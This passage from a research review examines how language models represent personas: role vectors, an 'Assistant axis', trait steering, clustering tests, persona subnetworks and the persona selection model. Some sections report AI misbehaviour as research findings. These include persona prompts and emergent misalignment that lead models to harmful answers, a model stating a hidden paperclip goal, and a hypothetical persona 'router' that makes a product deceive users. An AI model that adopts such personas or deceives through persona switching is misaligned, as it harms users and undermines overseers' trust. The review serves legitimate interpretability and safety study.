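| Components for 70% of the variance, roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components for 70% of the variance, traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

All of these numbers are small. If the role vectors pointed in random directions, PCA would need more than 200 components to explain 70% of the variance. The remaining 30% may still matter for telling similar characters apart, such as a pirate and a smuggler.

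The bard, the ghost and the leviathan lie towards one end of the first component, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant towards the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role vector aligned with this component in each model, and the values correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The models agree much less on later components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs roughly from collective characters (swarm, hive) to individual ones (teenager, amateur). These two models correlate at 0.89 on it, but neither correlates with Gemma above 0.61. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's is almost unrelated to theirs.

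The default Assistant sits at the edge of the first component and nearer the middle of the others. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the Assistant. They calculated their Assistant Axis separately, as a difference of averages, and its cosine similarity with the first component is more than 0.71 at the middle layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The angle between the two directions is therefore less than about 45 degrees, so they are clearly related but may still differ substantially.

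### What the list and the averaging contribute

The choice of roles affects which components PCA finds. Suppose each character is either fantastical (+1) or realistic (−1). This attribute has a variance of 1 if half the characters are fantastical, but only 0.19 if 5% are, in which case another attribute may determine the first component. Lu and colleagues developed their list with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and acknowledge that it is probably incomplete. Because all three models played the same roles and answered the same questions, the high correlations show that the models arrange this particular list similarly. A different list might change the first component in all three.

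Including partial role-play may also favour the Assistant direction. Qwen produced 463 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles had two vectors, one for full role-play and one for responses in which the model still called itself an AI. Each pair adds variation in how Assistant-like the speaker is. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trait vectors contained no such pairs, yet their first component still ran from traits one expects of the Assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) to traits such as flippant and bitter.

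Averaging has a larger effect. Suppose differences between roles contribute a variance of 1 to the activations, and everything else that varies between responses contributes 100. Persona then accounts for about 1% of the variance in single responses. Averaging 1,200 independent responses for each role reduces the 100 to about 0.08, so persona accounts for about 92% of the variance in the averages. The averages can therefore form a low-dimensional map even when single responses vary mostly in other ways.

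Lu and colleagues measured how much of the variance in activations persona space covers, using 18,777 Assistant responses to ordinary chat prompts. Its components covered between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model, and they suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. Even along the persona directions, much of the variation probably came from topic or tone, because the speaker was nearly always the Assistant. For example, a response about poetry may lie closer to the bard persona without being written in the bard's voice.

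An average over tokens also hides changes within a response. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for eight "reasoning personas", such as an interpreter, a planner and a verifier, which are closer to phases of work than to characters. They tracked these vectors token by token in four models. The interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a response, and the direction for the arbiter, which commits to an answer, was strongest at the end. The eight vectors overlapped so much that they covered the equivalent of only 1.9 to 3.7 independent dimensions. The researchers also used the activations' alignment with the vectors to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The persona vectors did not clearly outperform random directions, so a direction can carry useful information that has little to do with its label.

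A single trait may also consist of smaller parts. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a trait such as extraversion, they rank the features by how much each differs between prompts for high and low extraversion, then steer the model with a weighted sum of the top features. On this approach, extraversion is made up of several narrower directions, and a single persona vector summarizes them.

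### Steering whole characters

Steering can show whether the main direction affects behaviour, which PCA cannot do. Lu and colleagues gave each model 50 roles that are close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, and asked it five questions about its identity. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

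The axis therefore controls how far a model is from the Assistant, but a position on it does not identify a character. Angel and demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model that received a harmful request in the second turn of a conversation gave harmful answers more often if it had played the demon in the first turn than if it had played the angel. Across all roles, the position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

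Steering towards the Assistant is effective even when the prompt assigns the model a different persona. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time. Steering lowered this rate significantly, and in most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Activation capping, a safeguard that limits how far activations can move away from the Assistant, relies on the same effect.

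The direction seems to have some basis in the model before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran responses from the chat version of Gemma through the base version and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. This shows that the base model represents the characters in a similar way, but it was only processing text that the chat model had written, so the result does not show that it would play them on its own.

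Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, the speaker was more often a therapist or consultant and less often someone with a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", both models more often chose words like "friendly" and "helpful". Gemma also used fewer words for anxiety and sociability, and Llama used fewer for creativity and curiosity. Post-training appears to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model could already represent, and to have added the AI identity later.

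### Do traits add up?

In a linear factor model, trait directions should work in combination as well as alone. Adding the vectors for two separate factors should produce both traits, each about as strongly as its own vector would. Feng and colleagues found this for some combinations. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness on an adapted personality questionnaire. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

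Zeng and colleagues ran a more systematic test and got worse results. They steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits and compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone. In 64 pairs, both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in 40 both lost more than 20 points. A third of the 120 pairs formed from the 16 steerable traits collapsed in this last way, but none of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait did.

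A factor model would predict some of these failures. The list contains both "optimistic" and "somber", and opposite vectors should cancel. A theorem in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a moderate amount of a second vector is enough to express both traits when their directions are perpendicular. The theorem rests on assumptions about how traits lie in activation space. The paper also finds that subtracting a trait becomes harder the more closely it aligns with the one the researcher wants to keep.

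Steering strength is another possible cause. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at their maximum strength of 2.5. Together, two perpendicular vectors of equal length move an activation about 1.4 times as far as either does alone, perhaps beyond the range in which later layers work normally. Repeating the test at lower strengths would help distinguish this effect from a real interaction between traits. So far, simple addition is reliable for some pairs of traits, but there isn't enough evidence to assume it works for an arbitrary set.

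### The Big Five in people and in networks

Psychologists have used factor analysis on personality for much longer. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) summarises the history. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed about 18,000 English words for describing people. Over half a century, psychologists used factor analysis to reduce the list to five broad dimensions, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Studies in other languages have also supported a six-dimension model.

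In a five-factor study of personality, the cases are people and the variables are their ratings on many items. The factors describe how people differ, which does not imply that each person has five separate mechanisms. Similarly, the components of persona space describe how 275 characters differ when one network plays them, so they may not match any variables the network uses to produce a single character.

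Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for a direction in activation space for each of the Big Five personality traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave them five trait scores and a written self-description per character. They then gave the model the descriptions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each score. The five directions were nearly perpendicular. They also separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high end of each trait from those associated with the low end.

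Frising and Balcells show that a linear readout can recover the Big Five scores that the model itself assigned. This does not show that five is the natural number of directions, because a regression on five scores returns five directions whatever the structure of the activations. They also extracted the directions of highest variance without using the scores. These were almost perpendicular to the trait directions and did not steer the model reliably.

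Other studies disagree about whether the trait directions are independent. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) finds that they are "neither orthogonal nor independent", with agreeableness and openness among the correlated pairs. Forcing them to be orthogonal made steering much weaker. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bhandari and colleagues, and extracts vectors for combinations of traits directly rather than building them from single-trait vectors. *Personality Vector* (2025) finds overlap in the weights too. Its vectors, computed from models fine-tuned on different personalities, have cosine similarities above 0.3, and the paper suggests that this overlap causes interference when all five are merged.

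The extraction method could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a network has two activation coordinates, one for extraversion and one for agreeableness, and the traits correlate at 0.5 among the sampled characters. Extraverted characters are then more agreeable than average, so the difference of averages for extraversion points along (1, 0.5). The one for agreeableness points along (0.5, 1), and the cosine similarity between them is 0.8. Regression recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The traits would seem entangled under one method and independent under the other, even though the network is the same. Perpendicular vectors are also weak evidence for separate factors, since even two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

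Geng and colleagues did not choose a set of factors in advance. They used 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For 385 of these scales, they calculated how strongly the ratings on each pair of scales correlated across characters. They then extracted a vector for each scale from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting the mean activation for one end of the scale from the mean for the other, and calculated how similar each pair of vectors was. The rating correlations and vector similarities correlated at 0.77 across all 73,920 pairs, and at 0.71 with near-synonyms removed.

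Two components explained 59% of the variance among the vectors. One concerned intellectual competence and the other social warmth, the same two dimensions psychologists found in 1968 in people's judgments of trait words. The vectors also worked to some extent on new text. Geng and colleagues projected the quoted lines of 256 other characters onto them, and the resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. The weakest results came from characters who talk differently from how they act. Aladdin's clever speech, for example, made him look studious and disciplined, but human raters saw him as a spontaneous goof-off.

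The match is strong evidence that the model has learned which traits people associate with one another. However, the result covers one model, and Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this structure to produce behaviour. Their prompts also named famous characters ("You are Petyr Baelish"), which made extraction easier. Leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64 on the 220 scales where they could compare.

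The counts of two, four, five and 19 dimensions are compatible. Psychologists got five from ratings of people, Geng and colleagues got two main dimensions from trait vectors, and Lu and colleagues needed up to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance among whole characters. Each count depends on what the researchers sampled and where they stopped counting, so none of them is the true number of persona dimensions in a language model.

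### Position without boundaries or movement

The factor description works best as a coordinate system. A single direction, similar in three unrelated models, orders hundreds of characters by how much they resemble the Assistant, and shifting a model's activations along it changes who appears to be speaking. This makes the direction useful for monitoring a persona or adjusting it by degrees. The result supports a continuous representation of how Assistant-like a character is, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that every persona is a sum of independent traits.

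Lu and colleagues added their vector at every token, and Zeng and colleagues added theirs on every forward pass, so neither experiment shows whether the effect lasts after steering stops. Frising and Balcells steered only at the last token of the prompt. This changed which statements about extraversion the model chose for itself, in steps rather than smoothly, but it had no effect at any strength when the prompt also described an extraverted character. Lu and colleagues' steering did overcome persona prompts, and the difference may come from the number of tokens steered, the vectors or the tasks. None of these results shows whether the layers of the network resist a disturbance.

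The map doesn't show boundaries either, because each role appears on it as one or two averages, and an average can fall where there are no responses. Lu and colleagues calculated percentiles of the individual responses along the axis to set the limits for capping. Plotting those responses by role would show whether partial role-play fills the space between the Assistant and the pirate, or whether the model jumps from one to the other.

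## Do personas form separate clusters of activations?

Testing whether personas form clusters requires individual activations, because averages don't show whether the space between characters is empty. The gaps between groups must exist in the full activation space, which has thousands of dimensions. The groups must also stay the same when the prompts change, so if a researcher rewords the instruction to play a pirate and asks new questions, the new activations should still fall in the pirate group.

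Differences in topic and vocabulary may also cause the grouping, since pirates talk about ships and accountants about invoices. To control for this, researchers can feed the model the same reply under each instruction and compare the activations at identical tokens. Repeating this with several wordings of each instruction would show whether any remaining difference comes from the character or from the wording of the prompt.

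Two-dimensional plots are weak evidence for clusters. One method, t-SNE, arranges points so that close neighbours in the full space stay close. It does not preserve the distances between groups or their densities, and with some settings it breaks a continuous spread into separate groups. A plot along a direction chosen to separate two labelled groups can show a gap even if the labels were assigned by tossing a coin, because a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost always split 200 points perfectly. New points would fill that gap. PCA does not use the labels, so a gap in a PCA plot is a real gap in the sample, but it may exist only because the researcher left out the intermediate cases.

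### Opinions that a persona would share

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, used 14 sets of statements, one for each persona: the Big Five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political positions. Each set contains statements that fit the persona and statements that do not. For extraversion, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" fits and "I am quiet and don't socialize much" does not. The researchers fed the statements to three chat models (Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B) and recorded the activation at the last token in each of the 32 layers. They then ran PCA on the activations and measured how well the two kinds of statement separated.

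The separation was largest in the final third of the layers in all three models, and generally clearest in the last layer of Llama 3. One of the measures, the silhouette score, compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means tight groups that are far apart, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. For the five personality traits, Llama 3's scores rose from 0.50–0.64 in an early layer to 0.79–0.81 in the last. The score does not depend on scale, so activations growing larger through the layers cannot explain the rise.

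However, a continuum can produce the same score. If points are spread evenly along a line and we split it in the middle, the two halves have a silhouette score of about 0.63, even with no gap between them. If we first discard the middle third, the score rises to about 0.83. Cintas and colleagues may have removed the middle in a similar way, because they kept only statements whose labels had a confidence of at least 0.85, which excludes ambiguous cases. Their scores could therefore come from either two clusters or one continuous scale with its middle missing.

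Cintas and colleagues also compared personas with one another, using a search method called Deep Scan to find the entries of the activation vector that take unusual values for each persona. Of the 4,096 entries in Llama's last layer, all five ethical theories shared 719, and only 15 to 57 were unique to each theory. The four political positions shared 386, and 84 to 227 were unique to each. They infer that political views occupy more distinct regions than ethical ones. But two personas can have different values in the same entries and lie far apart, so shared entries don't show that personas overlap in activation space.

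Comparing one persona with the others on the same topic was the most informative test, because it partly controls for subject matter. Deep Scan picked out anti-LGBTQ statements with a precision of 0.97 and moral nihilism with 0.96. Its precision was only 0.47 for conservatism and 0.57 for liberalism, so about half of the statements it selected belonged to other political personas. This is evidence against the claim that conservatism and liberalism have distinct regions. Deep Scan separated whole topics much better than it separated these two personas, with a precision of at least 0.88, as one would expect if activations group mainly by subject.

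The models also only read these statements, so the results concern how a network represents a conservative opinion. This may differ from the network's state when it speaks as a conservative.

### One identity document and its paraphrases

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) studied a longer description of a single character, a 609-word Russian document that specifies the identity, drives and memory of an AI agent called YAR. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases by hand and prepared seven control documents of similar length and format for other agents, such as a fitness coach and a legal advisor. Vasilenko then ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and averaged the activations over all its tokens at three layers. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between pairs of documents. A "within" pair is two versions of the YAR document (the original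 or a paraphrase), and a "between" pair is one version and one control.

| Layer | Llama, within | Llama, between | Gemma, within | Gemma, between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 |
| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 |
| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 |

The YAR documents were roughly two and a half to three times closer to one another than to the controls. Vasilenko reports effect sizes (Cohen's d) above 1.8 throughout, though the usual formula, which divides the difference by the spread within the groups, would give about 4 on the published figures. The p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰, are less meaningful because they were calculated as if the 84 distances among 15 documents were independent. There are only 6,435 ways to split 15 documents into groups of eight and seven, so a permutation test on whole documents could not give a p-value below about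 0.00016. The grouping is nevertheless clear, and format does not explain it, because three further controls with the same headings and commands as the YAR document were much farther from the YAR group than its members were from one another.

The paraphrases' shared meaning explains why they cluster. Vasilenko also paraphrased one of the control documents, for a financial analyst, and those versions formed a tight group too. At layer 24 in Llama, their average distance was 0.0084 from one another and 0.0285 from other agents. Vasilenko accepts that paraphrases cluster in language models generally. The YAR group was somewhat tighter, but its document was about four times as long. Seven versions of a recipe would probably form a group as well, so a tight group doesn't by itself show that a document produces a persona.

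Other texts were at intermediate distances from the centre of the group. At layer 24 in Llama, a five-sentence summary of the YAR document was 0.069 from the centre, a scientific article about YAR 0.268, an unrelated article on protein folding 0.347 and a neutral prompt 0.762. Averaging over tokens may partly explain the intermediate distances, but they show no sign of a boundary around the identity.

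The grouping disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token of each document. At layer 8 in Llama, the average distance was 0.234 within the YAR group and 0.238 between that group and the controls. Shortening the documents to 512 or 256 tokens did not restore the grouping, although averages over the shortened documents still separated well. Vasilenko attributes this to the last token mainly encoding what is likely to come next. The result does not rule out a persona state, because a model that goes on to reply can retrieve information from every earlier token through attention. But it means that the average over a document is a poor substitute for measurements taken during the reply.

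Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test for attraction. Vasilenko never disturbed an activation to see whether it returned, and describes the claim as geometric rather than dynamical. Distances within the YAR group shrank between layers 8 and 24, but in Gemma the distances to the controls shrank by more (30%, compared with 23% within the group). All of the documents moved closer together, so the contraction was not specific to one identity.

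### A few deep personas and many shallow roles

Beckmann and Butlin argue, mainly from behaviour, that personas are discrete. A model can play any number of characters, and if each one counted as a persona, personas would have no natural boundaries. They propose that only a few characters are personas, and their candidates are the Assistant, the evil persona of emergent misalignment and the persona that claims to be conscious. Darwin or a pirate would be only a role, played by whichever persona is active. On this view, roles can vary continuously even if personas are separate.

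Some of the evidence that roles are shallow comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). They tested 15 historical roles, ten of them real people, on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. For each role, they collected false claims that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They trained a truth probe, a linear classifier that separates true from false statements by their activations, and scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, the aether claim's score should move towards 1.

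Llama identified as the character in every test answer when given a system prompt, and in 98% of answers after fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. But fine-tuning hardly moved the false beliefs on the truth scale, and the model usually gave them up when told that many experts disagreed. The table compares this fine-tuning with two other kinds of training on Llama. Open Character Training uses a written description of a character's values to train a model to prefer in-character responses, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

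| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model was not playing a historical figure, so the last row shows its shift on different claims, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model "believes" it. Even so, two models can claim an identity equally well and differ greatly in what else has changed.

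This supports a distinction between deep and shallow, but not the idea that some characters are inherently deep and others shallow. The same 15 characters were shallow after ordinary fine-tuning and deeper after Open Character Training, so depth depends at least partly on how researchers induce the character. Sturgeon and colleagues call their results a "spectrum", which also fits poorly with a sharp division between roles and personas.

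In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with villains. They induced Voldemort in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in four ways and scored each version from 0 to 1 on adoption depth (how firmly the model identifies as the character) and value drift (how far its behaviour moves towards harm). All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. With 32 biographical facts in the prompt, the model scored 0.48 for depth and 0.09 for drift, and it refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 0.72 and 0.41. When the fine-tuned persona was tied to special tags, the scores were only 0.59 and 0.09, even with the tags present.

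A two-sentence system prompt had the largest effect, with scores of 0.99 and 0.64, so prompted characters are not always shallow. Drift depended heavily on the exact instruction. "You are Lord Voldemort" alone gave a depth of 0.85 but a drift of only 0.18, while four versions that also told the model to stay in character gave drifts of 0.56 to 0.66. These personas had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 than on GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3 70B.

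The intermediate scores don't establish that the Assistant changes gradually into Voldemort, because they are also averages, and a mixture of fully Voldemort and fully Assistant answers could produce them. Berczi and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their scores cannot show whether the activations form clusters.

Two studies of role-play suggest that the default persona usually remains active while a model plays a fictional character. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared their actions at 3,846 decision points with the same models' actions without the persona. In about three-quarters of cases, the default action was already acceptable for the character. Where the two actions differed, the default was more cautious. *Too Good to be Bad* (2026) found that models play characters less faithfully the less moral those characters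 are.

The number of available personas may also differ between models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports results for two Chinese models, GLM and Kimi, when prompted to be Claude. GLM takes on a second character distinct from its default, while Kimi keeps its default style and behaviour.

### Do separable weights imply separable activations?

If the network stores personas separately, its weights might reveal this. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for a subset of weights that produces each persona. They ran a small set of sample responses for a persona through the model and gave each weight a score:

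score = |weight| × average size of the activation that the weight multiplies

For each output of a layer, the method keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the rest to zero, without any further training. The pattern of kept and zeroed weights is called a mask. On a multiple-choice test about characters from the series *Friends*, Llama 2 13B answered 42% of questions correctly with a mask and 18% with a prompt.

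The masks were nearly identical. Ye and colleagues used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which defines 16 personality types by four either-or choices, such as introvert or extravert. The masks for introverts and extraverts differed in only 1.34% of their entries, and those for judging and perceiving types in 0.76%. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two samples of responses from the same persona would also produce slightly different masks.

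Ye and colleagues also tested whether the masking caused the change in persona. They masked weights in Llama 3 8B so that it answered as an INFP, then restored one weight matrix at a time. Restoring a matrix in an early layer cut the number of "perceiving" answers from 15 to 6. The masked weights therefore affected its answers, but the test restored every missing weight in the matrix, not just the few that distinguish one persona from another.

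Even clearly separate masks would not imply separate activations. The method ranks weights and applies a cut-off, which turns gradual differences in importance into all-or-nothing ones. One version assigns each weight to whichever of two opposite personas gives it the higher score, so the masks are separate by design. Ye and colleagues state that the activations may still overlap. Separate activations would not imply separate masks either, because an unmasked network can produce very different activations for two prompts using the same weights.

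Their measurements of activations are also inconclusive. Representations for the neighbouring types INFJ and INFP had a cosine similarity of 0.97 at layer 25 and 0.99 at layer 39, and attempts to switch between these types failed. Such high similarity suggests overlap but does not prove it, since Vasilenko's documents for different agents had similarities of about 0.98 and still formed clearly separate groups. The documents within each group were even more similar to one another. To detect clusters, we need to know how widely individual activations spread around each persona's average.

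Each mask also creates a different network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with steering by persona vectors, which leaves the weights intact. Masks can remove up to 60% of the connections in each layer, which might affect fluency or reasoning. Ye and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.44 between the original model and its INFJ version at layer 25, but the pruning itself may have caused much of the difference.

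### Testing whether roles shade into one another

Characters may instead form a continuum, with apparent clusters reflecting the examples researchers chose. The evidence so far fits this reading at least as well. Cintas and colleagues removed ambiguous statements, and Vasilenko found texts at many distances from the supposed attractor. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to a region of persona space, which also suggests a soft boundary. The answer may vary by model. *The Assistant in Disguise* describes internal features that distinguish role-play from the default Assistant. In emotional conversations, these features became active immediately in a small Gemma model but gradually in Llama 3.1 8B.

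Researchers could run a first direct test on Lu and colleagues' vectors for 275 roles by checking whether the vectors form groups with gaps between them, or whether a continuous factor model predicts their positions equally well. A full test needs the activations from individual responses.

Llama 3.3 70B is the obvious model to use, because its weights are public and three of the studies cover it. Sturgeon and colleagues have published their statements, biographical facts and fine-tuning data, and Berczi and colleagues have released their code and data. A researcher could add facts about Voldemort one at a time, from none to 32, and record the activations each time as the model processes the same fixed replies. The replies should be fixed because a model that has just called itself Voldemort will have different activations because of those words alone. If the Assistant and Voldemort are separate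 clusters, few activations should lie between them at any number of facts, and extra facts should only change how many fall in each cluster. If there is a continuous range between the two characters, the whole distribution should move gradually from one to the other.

The same experiment could test whether personas are few and deep. Sturgeon and colleagues trained an emergently misaligned version of Llama 3.3 70B. If Beckmann and Butlin are right, activations from a deeply induced Voldemort persona should fall near those of the misaligned model when it gives harmful answers, while activations from a lightly induced one should stay in the Assistant's group. If the Voldemort activations instead formed their own group, or spread evenly between the other two, that would be evidence against Beckmann and Butlin's account.

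## Does the model infer its persona from the text as a hidden variable?

Berczi and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to introduce itself as Voldemort by giving it 32 biographical facts. One explanation is that the model infers from the facts who is speaking, then predicts what that character would write next. On this view the persona is a hidden variable, and the model has a degree of belief in each candidate, meaning only a probability that the network computes or that its outputs imply.

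### The persona selection model

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out this explanation for chat models in *The persona selection model* in February 2026. They claim that the network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. Like Janus, they distinguish the network, which they compare to an author, from its characters, which can have goals of their own.

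Some of their evidence is behavioural. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to reward any of this. However, a network could complete the paperclip sentence because the phrase is familiar, without inferring a character.

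The evidence from inside the network is stronger. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the chat version. When researchers inject features that are active for sycophantic or sarcastic humans in the training text, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic too. So the network seems to represent the Assistant with the same features it uses for other characters. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because the reused features may also be the easiest to interpret. They also treat fine-tuning examples as evidence about the character who wrote them. But a continuous factor model could fit all of these findings, since shared features do not imply that the network chooses among discrete characters.

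Other behaviour fits less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", then corrected itself, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake, may not know better, or may be using the number for something else, such as a coded message. Only the last case would be evidence against their model, and they attribute the odd answers mainly to the LLM's limited ability as an author. This is plausible, but almost any strange output could count as bad writing, which makes their model hard to refute, so quantitative predictions are a better test.

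### Does anything besides the persona drive behaviour?

Marks and colleagues leave this question open. They describe a possibility between the shoggoth and operating system views, in which a simple mechanism, the "router", selects personas and may pursue an aim that no persona has.

Their example has two personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the product still deceives its users. Someone who understood both personas perfectly would still need to know the rule for switching between them.

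They also report an experiment in which the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's turn. In one prompt, a user announces a coin flip. If it lands heads, the model will calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, the model will write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, still in the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 variants, including swaps of the two outcomes. The base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

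A model that only predicts the user's words should also give about 50%, because the outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on what the Assistant would enjoy. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the preferences, while on the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles the matter, but it rules out the strictest version of the hidden-variable account, in which the network only infers who is speaking and predicts what that speaker will say.

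### How belief should change with evidence

By Bayes' rule, a text changes the log odds between two candidate characters, c and c′, by the weight of the evidence that it contains. The text is a sequence of passages x₁ … xₙ, so its probability under each character is a product with one factor per passage. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [ P(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) / P(xᵢ | c′, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

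Each term measures how much better c predicts passage i than c′ does, given everything before it. If a villain is twice as likely as the Assistant to write each of nine passages, the nine favour the villain by 512 to 1. One more passage that the Assistant is 1,000 times as likely to write outweighs all nine. A second copy of a sentence adds almost nothing, because both characters may predict the repetition equally well once the sentence has appeared.

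### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a version of this rule, log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α). They assume that each answer that does not match a character lowers the log probability of the text under that character by a fixed amount. All N examples in their prompts matched the persona, so the evidence for it should grow in proportion to N. But earlier studies had found that models gain less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by N^(−α), which gives γN^(1−α).

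The steering term rests on a different assumption, that the log odds of the persona are a linear function of the activation. Adding m copies of the persona's vector to the activation then changes the log odds by a·m. Because this change does not depend on the text, it has the same effect as a change in the prior odds, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as altering the prior.

Besides psychopathy and moral nihilism, their personas were Machiavellianism, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona would answer yes to half and no to half, so a model could not match it just by agreeing with every statement. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences. The equation worked about as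 well for other models as for Llama 3.1 8B. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and at 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B.

The equation also predicts how many examples it takes to make the persona more likely than not. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the tipping point N* is (6/2)² = 9 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to 4, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 16. In the experiments, predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen. The 70B version of Llama switched after only a few examples.

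This is good evidence that examples and steering add up in log odds, but much weaker evidence for a discrete hidden persona. The predictions would be identical if a continuous factor z equaled a·m + b + γN^(1−α) and the network's last step converted z into a probability of answering "yes" or "no". The equation also works for a task that didn't involve characters. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama a task in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings, and the equation predicted how the model learned the new labels almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. If the network infers personas, it may do so with the same mechanism it uses to infer any task from examples.

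### Reading the belief from activations

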